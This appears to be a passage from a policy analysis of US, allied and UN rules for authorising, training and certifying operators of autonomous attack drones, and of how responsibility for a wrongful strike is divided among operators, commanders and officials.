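| Responsibility | What someone must decide | Who usually decides in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the weapon | Whether the forces may field this drone with this mode | The service that buys it and, for many autonomous weapons, three senior Pentagon officials |
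| Permitting the mode in an operation | Where, when and against what crews may use it | Commanders, through rules of engagement and other orders |
| Enabling it for one strike | Whether to switch it on now | The operator or a commander close to the fight, depending on the orders |
| Answering for an error | Who must explain a bad strike, pay for it or face punishment | Investigators, commanders and courts |

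A mode approved at one level may still be ruled out at the next. Pentagon officials might approve a search mode for use against tanks, but a commander might forbid it in a province with busy roads. Even where the commander permits it, the operator should leave it off in fog if it has not been tested in those conditions.

Confidence among lower ranks cannot replace a missing approval either. If the Department of Defense has fielded a drone only for terminal guidance, and a crew discovers that its software can also search for targets, a platoon leader's agreement is not enough to use it that way. Even the department's most senior field commanders need specific approval.

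### How a pilot ends up making a commander's decision

Armies have long separated the person who chooses a target from the person who fires. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education website, describes how this works with mortars. A trained observer identifies the target, checks it against the rules of engagement and sends a formal order to fire. The mortar crew carries out the order and does not select the target.

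The pilot of a small attack drone can do all of this alone within seconds, while watching compressed video through goggles. The drone typically carries an explosive comparable to a 60 mm mortar round. Unless someone has issued orders about who decides, any soldier who can fly the drone becomes a targeting authority, whatever their rank or legal training.

The article distinguishes between training, which gives a soldier skills; qualification, which certifies that those skills meet a standard; and authority, which a commander delegates. A soldier who passes every test of judgement could still need a commander's permission to strike, and the commander could give that permission to someone who has never been tested.

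As evidence of the danger, The Cove cites UN findings that drone pilots in Ukraine struck people on bicycles, in buses and in ambulances, although the pilots could see them. It also describes pilots who could not find their assigned target and attacked something else as their batteries ran low. The attacks on substitute targets support the case for a separate authority. The UN findings support it less clearly, because some of those attacks may have been deliberate, and an approval step does not restrain a force whose commanders want such attacks.

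Even with a small drone, the decision to attack may involve more than one person. In some Ukrainian units, according to The Cove, a reconnaissance operator reports a target to a duty officer, who orders a different pilot to attack it. The arrangement tends to break down when fighting speeds up or an unplanned target appears.

The Cove recommends placing drone pilots under a qualified observer by default. For a well-defined task, a commander could instead give the pilot a location and a target description before launch, and the pilot would need new permission for any other target. The article rejects leaving the whole decision to the pilot. One reader commented that making pilots depend on reconnaissance teams doesn't work, and that drone video shared over Delta, Ukraine's battlefield network, already lets commanders exercise control. Shared video could replace a separate observer only while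 the link works, and crews often want an autonomous mode because they expect to lose the link.

Autonomous modes complicate all these arrangements. With terminal guidance, lock-on may be the last chance for anyone to decide, so the person with authority has to approve before then. A search mode fits badly with permission for one described target, because nobody can approve a different vehicle that the drone finds while it has no link. The Cove therefore calls for the army to set out when soldiers may activate AI guidance, who can authorise it, and who is accountable.

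A force can delegate authority by mode. In a hypothetical example, a platoon commander may permit terminal guidance onto a vehicle that two people have identified, but only the battalion commander may permit a search. If a request to battalion takes six minutes and targets usually stay in view for four, crews will lose many of them. The battalion commander could therefore give advance approval for crews to search for self-propelled guns inside a marked area until 15:00, provided that nobody has seen civilians there and every friendly unit has confirmed its position within the last five minutes. If any condition fails, the permission lapses, and the operator can leave the mode off without anyone's agreement.

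### The training duties in the 2023 directive

Directive 3000.09 covers the training of commanders as well as operators. Without that training, a commander may not know that the mode has not been tested in fog, and may order a well-trained operator to enable it in those conditions.

| Duty | Weapons covered | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that operators have had training in the system and its tactics, so that they can exercise judgement and follow the law | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | The military service or defence agency |
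| Review training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the autonomy's limits in realistic conditions, including enemy interference | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | The military service or defence agency |
| Verify before fielding that the training has proved adequate and that operators and commanders use it | Autonomous weapons that need senior review | Three senior officials |
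| Use the weapon in a way consistent with its testing and its operators' training | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field of warfare |

A drone limited to terminal guidance therefore falls under the training duties, even though nobody above the service has to review it. Three senior officials, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must review most weapons that select their own targets. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. A prototype needs the review if the department puts it into operational use, but not if it stays in tests and exercises.

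The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. As written, the waiver removes the review's check on training but not the services' duty to certify operators. Soldiers who receive a drone under a waiver should therefore still have certified training, but no senior official outside the service has to verify its quality. The urgency is also likely to shorten the course.

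A law passed for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. They identify a gap in the law, which doesn't require another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

### What the directive leaves open

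The directive does not specify how long a course should last, which situations it should include, the pass mark or when a certificate expires. It also does not specify whether the service should test every operator or may certify a whole class that attended the lessons. "Periodically" could mean every year or every five years.

It also does not specify who may enable the mode for a particular strike, so commanders have to settle that in their own orders. The central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no precise definition.

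A certificate under the directive is poor evidence that its holder can judge when to leave the mode off. Suppose one service tests each operator every year on 300 scenes that call for refusal, with a limit on errors, while another gives a two-hour lecture and has an officer sign a form. The second service's course looks far too weak to produce operators who understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, but the directive sets no numerical standard that would prove it.

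The services must test changes to a weapon, and a substantial change to an autonomous weapon's software, targets or operating environment can require another senior review. However, the directive does not explicitly require operators to retrain after a software update. An operator who qualified on version 4.2 in March could therefore still hold a valid certificate when version 4.3, which performs worse in smoke, arrives in May. A careful commander could suspend the mode because its use no longer matches the operators' training.

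There is a reasonable case for leaving these details out, because the directive applies to everything from missile defence to small drones, and a single syllabus would suit none of them well. Michael Horowitz worked on the aircraft-identification experiments and, as a Pentagon official, was responsible for updating the directive in 2022. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the drafters meant it to adapt to new technology.

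But the department could keep that flexibility and still make training testable. It could require each service to set its own limit on how often operators wrongly enable the mode, expiry date for qualifications and rule for retesting after updates, and to record the results. Missile-defence and drone crews would have different standards, and an inspector could check each crew against its own.

Outsiders can't tell how well the present system works. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has largely declined to discuss how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review. The services might have demanding standards that they keep secret, or they might have hardly any standards.

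Basumallik and colleagues, citing the Congressional Research Service analyst Kelley Sayler, explain that the directive requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not to control it manually throughout. The directive also allows weapons that choose their own targets. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, which is misleading if it means that a person approves each target. With a search mode, people make nearly all the decisions about its use before activating it, so the quality of training matters more.

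### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. An annual review could help training keep up with software if the reviewers look at operators' results as well as the weapons' new abilities.

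Under the memorandum, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also test AI systems rigorously and ensure that they are reliable and controllable. President Trump did not tell the Pentagon to keep, strengthen or remove the directive's training duties.

He did order a new AI curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October. It is meant to teach staff across the national security agencies to follow the rules when using AI and to understand its abilities and limits. It could give drone operators useful background, but it could equally concentrate on office software, and operators could not tell from general knowledge of AI whether a particular drone works in snow.

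A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty revision could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. He warned that an enemy might manipulate a poorly tested weapon to cause an accident that would turn a host country against American bases. He asked six questions about these risks and requested answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported the following week that Gallego had not heard back.

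None of the six questions was about operator training, and the Pentagon could have answered them all by describing only tests and software. A full answer on friendly fire would have to cover training, though, because a crew that cannot recognise an outdated position report can defeat a good technical safeguard.

Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect some testing, since commanders do not want drones that miss or attack their own troops. It gives less reason to expect that operators will be trained well in when to leave the mode off, because a weapon's failures are visible, but a unit may never learn which accidents its operators prevented by not enabling the mode.

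The 90 days ended on 3 September, but by early December 2026 the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, so nobody outside the government can say whether the training clauses have changed. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it. A law passed for the 2024 fiscal year requires it to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

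If the Pentagon issues a revision, it could keep every training clause and still weaken training by shortening the tests that show where a weapon fails, because instructors can't teach a weapon's limits if nobody has measured them.

### The competing provisions in Congress

Congress has been working on its own rules for autonomous weapons in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The versions that the House and Senate committees drafted by the summer address these weapons differently.

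| | House committee version | Senate committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Pentagon updates its policy within a year of the bill becoming law | Congress writes much of the policy itself |
| Human role | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and stops the use of force | Systems must let operators supervise, intervene and take manual control |
| Records and testing | Less detailed | Records of target-selection data and logic, testing criteria, and a store of incidents and near misses |

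The account of the House version comes from Basumallik and colleagues, and most of the detail on the Senate version comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Neither source describes a pass mark or expiry date for operators' training. The Senate version would put the existing senior review into law. Depending on the exact wording, this might also protect the check on training.

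Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, added language to the Senate bill that requires "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the measure would effectively override the president's order if it became law. That may overstate its effect, because the Pentagon could still revise the directive as long as it met the standard Congress set.

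The House version would let investigators know before a bad strike who had permitted the mode and who could have stopped it, while the Senate version would give them records of what the software detected and why it chose the target. They need both to judge an operator fairly. A drone that explodes destroys its onboard data, so the crew's station would also have to save a copy while the drone is still connected.

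The Senate's store of near misses could improve training too. If a drone locks onto a friendly carrier and the operator aborts in time, there is no wreck to investigate, but instructors could turn the event into a training exercise for every unit with that drone. Operators would report such events only if they did not expect to be punished for it.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed. The committee did not say in its announcement which autonomous-weapons provisions had survived, and earlier drafts do not reliably show this, because negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions. The bill still needed final votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

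### Who would check the training

Enforcing training rules takes staff with enough time. In October the investigative agency GAO published an audit of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

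This division does not run the senior reviews of autonomous weapons or train drone crews, so the audit does not directly cover either. But the division's parent office issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, and operators learn a system's limits from test results. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

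The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, may take over part of this work. It is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together by 1 October 2027, but it needs legislation (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also said that each service would begin introducing new job categories for autonomy specialists. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 4 December for directing the services on these career fields and 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander.

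A dedicated career field could improve judgement if it keeps operators on the same kind of system for years, which the Army often failed to do with its Patriot crews. It could also give the services a common standard for certification, which the directive lacks. Neither benefit is certain, because the career field could just as easily standardise only flying and repair and leave decisions about autonomous modes to each unit.

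The memo quotes the command's approved mission, which focuses on building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and adapting them in use. Hegseth wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service. If it ends up supplying the drones, training the crews and pressing commanders to use both, it will have a reason to set an easy test. In that case, an outside body should check the pass marks and observe some of the tests.

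### British, NATO and UN rules

Britain and NATO rely more on broad principles. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and requires the relevant people to understand those systems and their outputs well enough. British ministers have repeatedly said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. This assurance is limited because "fully autonomous" has no agreed meaning, so it might not exclude a drone that searches for tanks inside an area a person has marked.

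The UK Ministry of Defence has also appointed senior officers for responsible AI, who published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). A unit can take a concern about training to a named officer. But the 2022 principles, like the American directive, contain no syllabus, pass mark or expiry date for operator training.

NATO adopted six principles for the military use of AI in 2021. They include lawfulness, clear human responsibility and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The alliance has no common licence for operators of autonomous modes, and each member trains and certifies its own operators. Members can also restrict what their own troops may do in a shared operation, so an American crew and a British crew with identical drones might have different permission to use the same mode over the same road. Their joint headquarters has to know about any such difference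 before it plans to use either crew. A British operator should not assume that an allied commander's request is enough to authorise the mode.

A UN group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. In 2019 the group agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2023 it agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the weapons' targets and how long and where they operate, and should give operators appropriate training and instructions. Like US policy, the agreed text leaves "appropriate" vague, and it is not a binding treaty.

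A growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The experts work by consensus, so a few opponents can block a text. Their talks in 2026 were to feed into a review conference of the treaty in November. States still had not agreed on any binding rules when the heads of the UN and the Red Cross appealed for urgent ones in August. A new treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and each would still have to turn a general duty to train into courses and tests.

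The proposals could change what operators need to learn. Under the ICRC's plan, for example, states would forbid letting a drone choose which people to attack, so operators would never have to judge whether to allow it. They would still have to judge the weather, the traffic and the age of a sighting before sending a drone to search for tanks.

### When an operator fairly bears responsibility

The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. Excluding the software makes sense because nobody can punish a neural network. It is harder to decide how to divide responsibility between the operator and everyone above them in the chain.

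The argument for holding a trained operator responsible is that the operator enabled the mode, knew from training when it might fail, and could have left it off. If operators could escape responsibility by blaming the software, crews would have less reason to check anything, and victims' families might find that nobody was held responsible for the deaths.

Each part of that argument can fail in practice. The operator may have known about fog in general but not that an update had made the drone perform worse in it. They may have had two seconds to react, or six drones to watch. They may have lacked the authority to refuse. A soldier must disobey a clearly unlawful order, but an order to use a drone slightly outside its tested conditions may be unwise without being clearly unlawful. Refusing it could end the soldier's career. The directive requires operators to take appropriate care but does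 not explicitly give them the right to refuse.

When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that view, an operator whose drone accepts no commands in the last 20 seconds does not breach the duty by failing to stop it then. Investigators would still have to ask whether enabling the mode was reasonable.

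Operators, commanders and the state can each be legally responsible. The treaty's most serious offences must be committed wilfully, so an honest mistake is not usually a war crime, but a military court may still punish an operator who neglected a duty. Commanders can be liable if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that subordinates were about to commit a breach and did not take feasible steps to prevent it. The state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation even if no individual deserves punishment.

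Suppose an autonomous drone strikes a van and kills the family inside. The fair answer depends on what investigators find.

| Finding | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The operator had five minutes and a working radio but skipped a required check that would have revealed the van | The operator |
| The operator reported untested fog, and a commander ordered the mode on anyway | The commander, and also the operator if the attack was clearly unlawful |
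| An update changed what the drone does after losing its link, and nobody told its crews | The people in the service and the company who released it |
| Officials approved the drone after tests that included no civilian vehicles, and it labelled the van as a military truck | Those officials, and also the operator if other evidence showed that the van was civilian |
| The van left a hidden track three seconds before impact, after careful checks by everyone | Perhaps no individual, though the state may still owe compensation |

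One person's responsibility does not reduce another's. A commander can be fully responsible for giving a reckless order, and an operator for ignoring a visible bus. When responsibility is spread this widely, people can still blame each other if nobody recorded who decided what. The House's proposal to identify the decision-makers in advance would reduce that danger.

Training records can count for or against an operator. An operator who passed a course that covered the danger of old position reports will find it harder to claim ignorance of that danger. If the course covered only flying and hitting balloons, the certificate is mainly evidence that the service sent someone to make a decision it had not taught them to make. An army that wants to hold operators responsible for their judgement must be able to show that it taught and tested that judgement.

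Investigators can use a simulator to check whether hindsight is distorting their judgement. They could give 20 other certified operators the same orders, information, workload and time to decide, without revealing how the attack ended. If only one of them enables the mode, the original operator probably fell below the standard the others met. If 14 do, punishing the original operator would be unfair and would leave 14 others likely to make the same mistake. In that case, the unit should suspend the mode in those conditions and find out whether the fault lies in the orders, the display or the training course.
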